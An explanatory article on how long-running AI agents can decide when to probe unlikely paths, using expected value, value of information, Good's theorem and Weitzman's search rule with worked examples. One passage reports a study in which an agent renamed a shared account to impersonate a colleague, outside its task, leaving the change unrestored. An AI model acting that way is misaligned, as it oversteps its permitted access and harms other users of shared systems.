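# When should a long-running AI agent pay to explore an unlikely path?

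## What does it mean for an AI agent to explore, and what does it cost?

In decision theory and machine learning, exploration is any action an agent takes mainly to learn something rather than to make progress. A mining company that drills a test hole is exploring, and so is a doctor who orders a scan before choosing a treatment. An agent commits when it stops exploring and acts on one path. Exploration uses resources that could have gone into the work itself, so an agent that checks everything never finishes. But if it never explores, it stays with the first workable method it finds.

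The problem has become practical for AI agents, which now work on some tasks for hours or days. During such a task, an agent repeatedly comes across paths that probably lead nowhere but would help a lot if they worked out, such as an unfamiliar library that might replace most of the code it was about to write, or an odd line in a log that might explain a fault. The agent can check the path with a probe, which is a single exploratory action such as a test, a search, a trial run or a question. Or it can continue on its default path, which is whatever it would do if it explored no further.

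### The agent loop

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, gives it tools such as a command line or a web browser and feeds the results back to it. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, treats the harness as separate from the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model plus its harness, which is closer to ordinary usage.

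Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message, which may report a finished job or ask a question.

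An early version of this loop appeared in *ReAct* (2022), an experiment with Google's PaLM-540B model. *ReAct* expanded the set of things the model could do from A, the actions that the environment allows, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. This made writing down a thought something the model could do at any step, and the model chose when to think and when to act. Agents still alternate between reasoning, action and observation, but the loop doesn't mark which actions are exploration. It handles a command that inspects a folder in the same way as one that deletes it.

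### What makes a task long

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between the starting state and completion. Horizon is a property of the task, not the model. A model that can read a very long prompt may still fail at a long task, and a harness that summarises as it goes can complete a long task using short prompts. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single step count can determine whether a task is long-horizon, partly because repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. They call a task long-horizon when success depends on remembering earlier results, keeping track of what depends on what, or recovering from mistakes over many interactions.

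METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, draws the line in a similar place. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many workers could solve them side by side. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. (METR's widely quoted "time horizon" is a measure of difficulty, stated as the time a human expert would need. It does not say how long an agent runs.)

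This dependence between steps gives exploration much of its value. In a debugging job, a fact the agent learns in the tenth minute can affect every decision after it. The relevant horizon for exploration is therefore the number of later decisions in which the agent can use a finding. That number shrinks as the work nears its end, even if the task is very long.

### Looking, trying and thinking

Agents explore by looking, trying and thinking. Looking means reading files, searching or asking someone, and it usually doesn't change the environment. Trying means running an option to see its result, such as installing an unfamiliar library and running the tests with it, or timing a new method on a small sample. Thinking means using computation to consider alternatives before acting. It adds no new facts about the outside world, but it can reveal a consequence of facts the agent already has, such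 as that a planned method can't handle a file format the agent saw an hour ago.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a task that consists almost entirely of trial and error. A hidden function assigns a value to every point between 0 and 10, with many moderate peaks and one very high but narrow peak. The model names a point, learns its value, and can do this a fixed number of times, 36 in one version. It has no file to read that would reveal the high peak, and reasoning only helps it choose which point to test next.

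In real work, though, the same action can serve either purpose. An agent explores when it runs a test suite to locate a bug, but it is mostly confirming its work when it runs the same suite on a finished repair. Any figure for how much agents explore therefore depends on how the researcher sorts actions and what they count.

Two studies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, differ widely on how much of an agent's work goes to reading and investigating code. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, counted rounds, each consisting of one model response and the tool call that follows it. Searching code, inspecting files and tracing causes took about 30% of rounds, while editing and debugging took 34%. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, counted tokens, the fragments of text that models process and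 providers charge for. Reading took 76.1% of tokens, running programs 12.1% and editing 11.8%. The two teams used different harnesses, but much of the gap probably comes from the unit, because opening a file takes one round and can add thousands of tokens. Neither share measures exploration exactly, since agents also read files just to edit them, and the 30% leaves out exploratory work in other phases, such as reproducing the bug at the start. Newer agents may also divide their effort differently from Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

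### The costs of a probe

Money is the easiest cost to count, but a probe keeps adding to the bill after it ends. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing the cost of coding agents, points out that every call to the model includes the conversation so far, so token use grows with both the number of calls and the amount of text each one replays. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file in round 10 of a 50-round run, the file goes back to the model in each of the 40 remaining rounds, adding 200,000 tokens unless the harness trims it. Providers charge far less for recently processed text. By Bai and colleagues' figures, a token the model writes costs roughly eighty times as much as one it rereads. Even so, rereading was the largest expense in every phase of the work they examined.

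Agents are also poor at predicting this cost. Bai and colleagues asked eight models to estimate their token use before starting a task. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, where 1 is perfect, and the estimates were consistently too low. Making the estimate cost about a third as much as the task itself for Sonnet 4.5, and under 6% as much for GPT-5.2. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy either. When the same agent attempted the same problem four times, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

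Exploration also takes time, and somebody may be waiting for the result. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. A ten-minute probe might be sensible in one of the longest turns, though it would be far too long for a typical one.

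Asking the user a question often takes the agent very little time, but it takes up the user's attention. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason (35% of stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete instruction. Users also have limited patience when the agent keeps working without asking, and 17% of their interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

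The agent also gives up whatever it could have done instead. In the hidden-function task, each query near a moderate peak leaves one fewer for the rest of the range. On a real task, the minutes before a deadline and the space in the context window (the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call) are limited in the same way.

The effects described so far fall on the agent's own task or the person who set it, but exploration can also harm other people, and that harm can outlast the run. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most probes are far milder than that, but even a mild one can affect other people if it is careless. Wang and colleagues, in their study of long-horizon failures, describe a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague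 named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", an action outside its task, then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. Nobody restored the account, and resetting the agent to an earlier state would not have restored it, because the change was in a system that other people shared.

### Expected value, prior and posterior

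Decision theorists weigh possible losses against uncertain gains by calculating expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a program crashes and an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that an outdated library is to blame. This initial probability is its prior. Updating the library would save 60 minutes if the library is to blame and waste 20 minutes if it is not. The expected value of updating is 0.2 × 60 − 0.8 × 20 = −4 minutes, so on average the agent does better to leave the library alone.

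Now the agent reads the error log and finds a warning that appears in 90% of crashes caused by the library and 30% of other crashes. Out of 100 crashes like this one, the library would cause 20, and 18 of those would show the warning. Of the other 80 crashes, 24 would show it too. The library would therefore cause 18 of the 42 crashes with the warning, or about 43%. This revised probability is called the posterior, and the method for calculating it is Bayes' rule. At 43%, updating the library has an expected value of about +14 minutes, so the agent should do it.

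Without the warning, the probability would have fallen to about 3% and the agent would have left the library alone, as it had already planned. Before opening the log, the agent had no reason to expect the probability to rise or fall on average, because a 42% chance of ending at 43% and a 58% chance of ending at 3% average out to the 20% it started with.

### A slow method and an unlikely shortcut

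Suppose a coding agent has to process a large archive. Its default path works but is slow. The agent suspects that a different method would do the same job and save 300 minutes (G). If it adopts the method and it fails, the agent has to undo the change and return to the default path, losing 200 minutes (L). It could first test the method on a small sample, a probe that takes 10 minutes (c). All three figures are relative to using the default path from the start.

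| Quantity | Meaning | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| G | gain if the agent adopts the method and it works | 300 |
| L | loss if the agent adopts the method and it fails | 200 |
| c | cost of the probe | 10 |

Suppose the agent gives the method a one-in-ten chance of working. Adopting it untested then has an expected value of 0.1 × 300 − 0.9 × 200 = −150 minutes, which rules that out. Running the sample first may still be worthwhile. It takes ten minutes whatever the result, and nine times out of ten it only confirms what the agent already believed, but one time in ten it lets the agent save five hours. Whether the sample is worth running at those odds, or at one in fifty, depends on the exploration threshold, which is the lowest probability of success that justifies the ten minutes.

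Two lines of theory bear on the question. The first concerns the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after a probe instead of before it, not counting the resources the probe uses. *Decision frameworks for restoration & adaptation investment*, which applies the method to the Great Barrier Reef, traces it to work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard in 1961. Ronald Howard developed the idea in 1966 with the example of a construction company deciding how much to pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance. The second, bandit theory, is older and deals with repeated choices. In 1933 William Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments when nobody knows which is better and each result can inform the next patient's care. Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern mathematical form in 1952. Its name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed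 bandits", because a gambler can learn their payout rates only by playing them. If the coding agent's archive is a one-off job, a value-of-information calculation is enough. If more archives are waiting, the problem starts to resemble the gambler's, because a ten-minute trial today could save hours on each of them.

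## How likely must a path be before checking it is worthwhile?

The archive example becomes a single decision if the agent has one untried method, one probe and no further archives waiting. Assume for now that the probe is perfect, so the ten-minute sample succeeds if the method works and fails if it doesn't. The agent adopts the method after a success and returns to its default path after a failure. If p is the probability that the method works, the agent gains G with probability p and pays c either way. The expected value of probing is pG − c, which is positive when

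p > c/G

For the archive, the exploration threshold c/G is 10/300, or about 3.3%. If the method has a one-in-ten chance of working, the sample saves 30 minutes on average and takes 10, for a net gain of 20 minutes. At one in fifty, it saves only 6 minutes on average, so the agent should skip it. The loss L doesn't affect the threshold here, because an agent with a perfect probe never adopts a method that fails.

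The minimum chance of success that justifies a probe is proportional to how long the probe takes. If success would save 300 minutes, a one-minute probe needs a 1 in 300 chance to be worthwhile, and an hour-long probe needs a 1 in 5 chance.

### When a path is probably good

The agent can also adopt the method without testing it, which has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. This is zero when p = L/(G + L), which is 200/500 = 40% for the archive. An agent with no probe should therefore adopt the method if p is above 40% and keep to its default path if p is below 40%.

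When p is above 40%, the agent already intends to adopt the method, so the probe helps only when it shows that the method fails, which saves 200 minutes of wasted work. On average the probe saves (1 − p)L minutes, which exceeds the time it takes, c, when p is below 1 − c/L, or 95%. A perfect probe is therefore worthwhile when p is between 3.3% and 95%, so even an agent that is 90% sure of the method should spend ten minutes testing it.

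A probe is worth most at a prior of 40%, where the agent would otherwise be indifferent between the two choices. Its value there is 0.4 × 300 = 0.6 × 200 = 120 minutes. In general, the maximum is GL/(G + L). If a probe takes more than two hours, the agent shouldn't run it at any prior.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, order a test or do neither. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out both limits in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They called the lower one the testing threshold and the upper one the test-treatment threshold, and advised doctors to test only between them.

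### A probe that can be wrong

A test on a small sample can mislead. It might succeed because the sample happens to leave out a file format the method can't handle, or fail because of an unrelated configuration mistake. Let s be the true-positive rate, the probability that the test succeeds if the method works. Let f be the false-positive rate, the probability that it succeeds if the method doesn't work.

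An agent that adopts the method only after a success now has three possible outcomes. With probability ps the method works and the agent adopts it, gaining G. With probability (1 − p)f the method doesn't work but the agent adopts it anyway, losing L. Otherwise the agent stays on its default path. The expected value of probing is

psG − (1 − p)fL − c

and setting this to zero and solving for p gives the threshold:

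p = (c + fL)/(sG + fL)

With s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, this is (10 + 20)/(240 + 20), or 11.5%. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) derive the same formula for medical tests, counting any harm from the test as part of its cost. They trace the underlying calculation to Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it in 1884 to work out the average profit from tornado forecasts.

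The one-in-ten method is well above the threshold for a perfect probe but below the threshold for this one. Out of 100 such methods, 10 would work, and 8 of those would pass the probe. Of the 90 that wouldn't work, 9 would also pass. Adopting all 17 would save 8 × 300 = 2,400 minutes and waste 9 × 200 = 1,800. The net saving is 600 minutes, or 6 minutes per probe, which is less than the 10 minutes each probe takes.

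Most of the rise from 3.3% to 11.5% comes from false positives. Without them, the threshold would be 4.2%, even if the sample missed one good method in five. A slower but stricter test can therefore be the better choice. If doubling the sample to 20 minutes cut the false-positive rate to 2%, the threshold would fall to 9.8%, and the method with a one-in-ten chance of working would just become worth testing.

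A probe has value only if its result could change the agent's decision. If the method's probability starts below 40%, a success must raise it above 40% for the agent to adopt the method. Starting from 10%, a successful sample raises the probability to 8/17, or 47%, which is enough. Starting from 5%, a success raises it only to about 30%, so the agent would stay on its default path whatever the result, and the probe would be worthless even if it took no time. A success can change the decision only if the starting probability is above fL/(sG + fL), or 7.7%. Between 7.7% and 11.5%, the improvement is too small to justify spending ten minutes on the probe.

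The same reasoning gives an upper limit. When the agent already plans to adopt the method, a failed sample must be convincing enough to stop it. The limit is

p = ((1 − f)L − c)/((1 − f)L + (1 − s)G)

which is 70.8% for the archive. Above that, the sample would reject too many good methods, or the agent would have to disregard its failures. The value of the sample still peaks at 40%, where it is worth 84 minutes instead of 120.

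Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, applied both limits to feverish patients in Burkina Faso, using data from 5,220 people. Counting only deaths, they found that a rapid test made sense for patients aged five or over in the rainy season if the probability of malaria was between 3% and 60.9%. The actual probability was 25.1%, so a nurse should test. For younger children in the same season, the probability was 63.1% and the upper limit was only 3.2%. Untreated malaria is so dangerous at that age that even a negative test wouldn't justify withholding the drug, and the nurse should treat the child without testing.

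Bisoffi and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which health workers kept treating patients for malaria after negative results. A test adds cost but no value if nobody acts on its result, however accurate it is. When the researchers included money in the calculation, the test was worth at most €0.64 per older patient in the rainy season but cost €0.71, so testing these patients was not worthwhile at any probability of malaria.

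### Perfect and sample information

Decision theorists have standard names for the two quantities in these calculations. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average payoff of an agent that learns the truth before choosing, minus the best average payoff it could get by choosing now. If U(a, w) is the payoff of action a when the true state of the world is w, then

EVPI = Σ P(w) max U(a, w) − max Σ P(w) U(a, w)

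where each sum runs over the possible states and each maximum over the available actions. In the first term the agent picks the best action for each state separately. In the second it has to pick one action for all of them.

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the corresponding figure for evidence that may be wrong. The agent finds the best action after each possible result, averages the expected payoffs of those actions, weighted by how likely each result is, and subtracts the best expected payoff without the evidence. Neither figure subtracts the time the probe takes. The table gives both in minutes for the archive, along with the best choice when the imperfect sample takes ten minutes.

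| Chance that the method works | Best choice without a probe | EVPI | EVSI | Best choice with the imperfect sample available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | default path | 6 | 0 | default path |
| 5% | default path | 15 | 0 | default path |
| 10% | default path | 30 | 6 | default path |
| 20% | default path | 60 | 32 | run the sample |
| 40% | either | 120 | 84 | run the sample |
| 60% | adopt | 80 | 36 | run the sample |
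| 80% | adopt | 40 | 0 | adopt untested |

An agent often has little idea how reliable a probe will be, but because EVSI can never exceed EVPI, it can reject any probe that takes longer than the EVPI. At a 2% chance, for example, even a perfectly designed ten-minute investigation of the method would take more time than it saved on average. EVPI is less useful for accepting probes. At 5%, EVPI is 15 minutes, but the EVSI of the imperfect sample is zero.

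### Good's theorem

Neither quantity can be negative in these calculations, although true information can lead to a worse decision. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) gives an example in which someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so the person plans to stay in. Then they learn that it isn't raining, which raises the average for going out to 10. They go out, find that it is windy and get 6 instead of 8.

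In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that such bad luck can't outweigh the benefits on average. According to his theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility never lowers its expected utility by collecting free information before it decides. Its expected utility rises if there is some chance that the information will make another choice better than its original one. In the weather example, finding out whether it is raining raises the person's expected payoff from 8 to about 9.3. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to an earlier version that Hosiasson published in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left another in an unpublished note.

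The proof rests on the fact that an informed agent can still do whatever it would have done without the information. Suppose the agent would have chosen action a. After each possible result e, it can choose a again, or it can switch to something that now looks better. Its expected utility after each result is therefore at least as high as that of a. Averaging over the results gives

Σ P(e) max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) E[U(a) | e]

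The right-hand side is the best expected utility without the information, because the average of the agent's posteriors is its prior.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise the country's total income after tax. It can impose one tax regime everywhere or choose the best one for each state. Choosing state by state can't produce a lower total, since the government could always give every state the same regime.

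The proof applies only if the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The observation must not affect whether the available actions will succeed, which rules out a probe that damages the system it examines. Getting the information must also take no money, time or other resources, and must not make the agent miss other opportunities.

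### Costs and misleading evidence

By that standard, almost nothing an AI agent looks up is free, since even a short file makes later calls more expensive. This limits where the theorem applies in practice but doesn't contradict it, because the agent can subtract the cost of a probe from its value, as in the thresholds above. Pettigrew adds that the agent should compare the probe with its other options, so a sample with a positive expected value can still be a poor choice if the agent has a better use for the ten minutes.

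The theorem can fail when the agent misreads the evidence. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner answers "rose or teal" if it is either of those colours, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. A listener can accept a bet that wins 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Before asking, the listener should decline, because the bet loses a third of a unit on average. But a listener who takes the answer literally will raise the chance of teal to one half whichever answer they hear, and the bet will then look favourable. They will therefore always bet, and on average do worse than someone who never asked.

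A listener who knows how the owner chooses the answers avoids this trap, because they can infer from "teal or ochre" that the handkerchief is ochre. An AI agent has a similar problem when it reads a log that records only certain kinds of failure. It has to consider why an entry was recorded as well as what the entry contains.

Ahmed and Salow describe a harder case in which the observer can't make that correction. Someone glances at a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and can judge the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of those three are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the true position is odd. The same error arises at every position, so someone betting on whether the position is odd or even would do better not to look. Critics object that observers can always tell what evidence they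 have, which would make the example fail. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious when perception is imprecise.

### When others react

Information can also hurt an agent when others know the agent has it. Suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price equals 12 minus the total number of units they make. If both choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose the second firm will see the first firm's output before choosing its own. The first firm can make 6 units, knowing that its rival's best response is to make only 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second earns 9, which is 7 less than the second firm earned without the information.

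*Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) studies when games have this negative value of information, and opens with the example of a player who is worse off for seeing the first mover's choice. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that almost any pattern is possible. Information can help both players, only the player who receives it, or only the other player, or it can hurt both. They found one class of games without these effects, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss and the players share the same beliefs.

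Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, disputes the usual interpretation, which compares the outcomes of two separate games in which the players know different things. Neyman argues that both situations belong inside a single larger game, and proves that a player who alone becomes better informed can't be worse off there. In the example of the two firms, if the second firm looked in secret, the first would still make 4 units and the second would still earn 16, so the second firm loses money only because its rival expects it to look.

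This exception hardly matters for most of an agent's work, since a software library, for example, doesn't change its behaviour when tested. It matters more in a negotiation. An agent that asks a supplier how soon it could deliver may reveal that its user is in a hurry, and the supplier may raise the price. The agent should count that risk as part of the cost of asking.

### Risk avoidance

Good's theorem also depends on the rule that agents should maximise expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an alternative in which a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. Part of the motivation is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, present a version with small sums. Many people prefer a certain $1,000 to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1,000, a 10% chance of $2,000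 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $2,000 to an 11% chance of $1,000. Each choice seems reasonable, but no way of valuing the sums makes both maximise expected utility.

Buchak's formula starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², improvements count for less relative to the worst case. With this function and a perfect ten-minute probe, the lower threshold for the archive rises from 3.3% to 18.3%, because p² × 300, rather than p × 300, must exceed 10.

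Under Buchak's formula, an agent can prefer not to see the imperfect sample even when it is free. Suppose the method has a 20% chance of working. An agent that runs the sample and adopts the method after a success has an 8% chance of losing 200 minutes, a 76% chance of no change and a 16% chance of gaining 300. The formula values this at −200 + 0.92² × 200 + 0.16² × 300, or about −23 minutes, which is worse than the zero it assigns to skipping both the sample and the method. The agent also can't plan to look at the result and then decline the method, because after a success the method would have a two-in-three chance of working and the formula would value adopting it at about +22 minutes. Under ordinary expected utility, the same free sample is worth 32 minutes.

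Other theories share this problem with Buchak's. Under the sure-thing principle, an agent that would prefer one option whether or not some event occurs should also prefer it before finding out. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a 1988 proof by Peter Wakker that any theory violating this principle will sometimes advise against free evidence, provided the agent chooses afresh after seeing it.

One response is that such an agent must be irrational, because someone could charge it a fee for withholding a free test result. Ahmed and Salow report the replies that nobody is in a position to run this scheme in practice, and that the agent isn't giving up anything it could really have had, because it knows it would change its mind after seeing the result. Another response is to let the agent bind itself to its earlier plan. If it could commit to the default path whatever the sample showed, looking would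 be harmless but of little use.

Buchak herself suggested that avoiding evidence might be sensible in practice but still a failure of inquiry, since more evidence should make beliefs more accurate. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this defence doesn't work. If an agent may be cautious in pursuing its other goals, it should be allowed the same caution in pursuing accurate beliefs, and a cautious agent will sometimes expect evidence to harm its accuracy more than improve it. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion or reject this kind of risk avoidance.

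Ordinary expected value is the more natural benchmark for an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions with minutes at stake in each, because the gains and losses largely average out. Caution is easier to justify when a single loss could be severe or permanent, which is a separate problem from the time lost to a wasted test.

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that the counterexamples don't refute. A rational agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up, even if it never learns the answer. In the archive example, the agent could write a script that tries the new method on each file, checks the output and switches to the slow method if the check fails. If the script adds almost no work and the check is reliable, the agent gets much of the benefit of the new method without deciding whether it works in general.

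### Errors in the estimates

These thresholds depend on numbers the agent has to guess. With a perfect probe and a prior below 40%, the expected saving depends only on the product pG, so errors in the two estimates multiply. If the agent estimates a 10% chance of saving 300 minutes, a ten-minute probe would still break even if either number were overestimated by a factor of three. But if both are overestimated by a factor of two, the true average saving is 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 minutes, and the probe takes longer than it saves on average.

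The next table shows how the lower threshold moves when one quantity changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Perfect probe | Imperfect probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| G falls to 150 minutes | 6.7% | 21.4% |
| G rises to 600 minutes | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| L rises to 400 minutes | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| c rises to 20 minutes | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| f rises to 20% | does not apply | 17.9% |

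Doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the false-positive rate, because the two appear in the formula only as the product fL. An agent that underestimates its tests' false-positive rate will therefore explore unlikely paths it should skip, even if its estimates of p and G are correct.

Errors in p matter most near the thresholds. An agent that confuses 20% with 50% will run the sample in either case, but confusing 2% with 5% can reverse its decision about a perfect probe. Phrases like "very unlikely" are too vague here, since people might use them for both of those chances. The agent needs to be well calibrated at low probabilities, so that about 5% of the paths it rates at 5% turn out to be good. An agent that is unsure of p can still use its average estimate for a single decision. For example, if it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 18%, it can use 10%.

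With a perfect test, running it unnecessarily also wastes at most ten minutes, while skipping it when it would be useful can lose up to 110 minutes on average. That favours testing when the agent is in doubt. The advantage shrinks with an imperfect test, because an agent that overestimates p also trusts a successful result too much. If it believes p is 20% when it is really 2%, running the test and acting on the result wastes about 25 minutes on average, well over the time the test itself takes. An agent that believes p is 5% when it is really 20% skips the test and loses 22 minutes.

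An estimate of G is especially suspect when a large payoff drew the agent's attention to the path, because the highest of many rough estimates are more likely than the rest to be too high. In the malaria study, the treatment decision depended on such a figure. Bisoffi and colleagues valued preventing a death at between €525 and €3,150, using benchmarks for cost-effective health spending. Treating a young child without a test was justified if the probability of malaria was above 1.1% at the higher value, or above 5.4% at the lower one. The actual probability in the dry season was 3.2%, so treating every feverish child was better than treating none only at the higher value.

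## Which path should be checked first, and when should checking stop?

An agent often has several untried methods but can use only one in the end. Suppose a coding agent has a default method that works and two others that might be faster. Testing either one takes 5 minutes and shows for certain whether it works. The modest method has a 50% chance of saving 100 minutes, and the long shot has a 10% chance of saving 300. A method that doesn't work saves nothing. The agent has to decide which method to test first and, after seeing the result, whether to test the other.

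*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a general version of this problem, called Pandora's problem. Pandora has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She knows how likely each possible reward is and what each box costs to open, but seeing inside one box doesn't help her predict what is in the others. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, keeping the best reward she has found or a fallback reward if that is better. For the coding agent, the boxes are the untried methods, opening a box is a perfect probe, and the fallback is the default path.

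Weitzman's example is a research department that needs a cheaper way to make a product and can develop one or both of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The department should start with omega, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky and saves more on average. The best plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha, because the department can stop if omega succeeds, whereas if it starts with alpha and saves only 55, it will want to develop omega as well.

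### The reservation value

Weitzman's solution gives each box a single number, its reservation value. This is the sure payoff z at which an agent is indifferent between stopping and opening the box. If X is the reward inside and c is the cost of opening it, then z satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would improve on z. An agent that already holds more than z should leave the box closed, because the average improvement would be smaller than the cost. If a box contains V with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation becomes c = p(V − z), which gives

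z = V − c/p

The reservation value is 100 − 5/0.5 = 90 minutes for the modest method and 300 − 5/0.1 = 250 minutes for the long shot.

Under the rule, an agent that opens another box should choose the closed box with the highest reservation value. It should stop when the best reward it has found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The coding agent should therefore test the long shot first, and the modest method only if the long shot fails. This order saves 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 − 5) − 5 = 65.5 minutes on average.

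If the agent starts with the modest method, it should test the long shot even if the modest method works, since a saving of 100 minutes is below the long shot's 250. It then always runs both tests and saves 65 minutes on average. Starting with the long shot saves half a minute more on average, because one time in ten the long shot works and the agent can skip the second test. Starting with the modest method and stopping if it works is a worse mistake, since it saves only 57.5 minutes on average.

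Scully and Terenin (2025) show in *The Gittins Index* that an agent can choose the wrong order if it ranks methods by how much it would gain from testing each one and then stopping. For example, suppose an agent already holds a reward of 10 and can open two boxes, each of which reduces its payoff by 1 when opened. The first has a 50% chance of containing 14, and opening only that box raises the agent's expected payoff by 1. The second has a 20% chance of containing 18, and opening only that box raises it by 0.6. But the second box has the higher reservation value, 13 compared with 12, so the agent should open it first. This gives an expected payoff of 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order. The loss from choosing the wrong order is small here, but Scully and Terenin cite a proof that it can be arbitrarily large.

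Outcomes below an option's reservation value don't affect that value, because an agent that finds one can keep what it already has. A larger best case raises it. Weitzman concluded that a searcher should look early at options with a small chance of a large reward, even though another option may be more likely to provide the reward the searcher keeps. In the coding example, the agent ends up using the long shot 10% of the time and the modest method 45% of the time.

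The ranking is different when every success is worth the same. An agent looking for a workaround to a fault may not care which one it finds. If so, it should start with the workaround that has the highest probability of success per minute of testing. One with a 5% chance of working that takes one minute to test comes before one with a 40% chance that takes ten.

The rule also works for a test that can be wrong, provided the agent can run it only once on each path and never adopts a path that fails. The reservation value is then the expected net gain from the test divided by the chance of a positive result. The archive method from earlier saves 300 minutes if it works and wastes 200 if it doesn't. If it has a 20% chance of working, a ten-minute sample that is always right gives it a reservation value of 250 minutes. If the sample instead passes 80% of good methods and 10% of bad ones, the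 value drops to 92 minutes. An unlikely path is therefore worth testing early only if the test is reliable.

### Why the rule is optimal

Weitzman proves that if a plan opens another box before the one with the highest reservation value, moving the highest one to the front improves the plan. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, describe a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that makes it easier to see why that box should go first.

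We can picture that proof by imagining a backer who pays for every test and, in return, receives the excess whenever the agent adopts a method that saves more than its reservation value. By the definition of z, the backer breaks even on average if the agent adopts every method that turns out to exceed its reservation value, and loses if the agent sometimes passes over such a method.

The agent now tests for free but keeps at most 90 minutes from the modest method and 250 from the long shot. At best, it always collects the larger of these capped savings, which averages 0.1 × 250 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 90 = 65.5 minutes. The real net saving is the agent's and backer's combined gain. Since the backer can't gain on average, no plan can have an average net saving of more than 65.5 minutes.

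Weitzman's rule reaches that limit. An agent that starts with the modest method falls below it because, in 5% of cases, both methods work. The agent then adopts the long shot, and the backer never receives the 10 minutes due from the modest method. The average loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, which is the gap between the two orders.

### The threshold when the agent already has a good option

Suppose the agent already holds a payoff y. Opening a box is worth its cost if the reservation value V − c/p is above y, which means that

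p > c/(V − y)

This is the earlier threshold c/G, with the gain measured from the best option so far instead of the default path. The table shows this threshold for a perfect ten-minute test of a method that might save 300 minutes.

| Minutes the agent can already save | Lowest chance of success that justifies the test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 10% |
| 250 | 20% |
| 280 | 50% |
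| 290 or more | never |

An agent should test an idea with a one-in-ten chance of working if it has found nothing better than its default path, but it should skip that idea once it has found a way to save 250 minutes.

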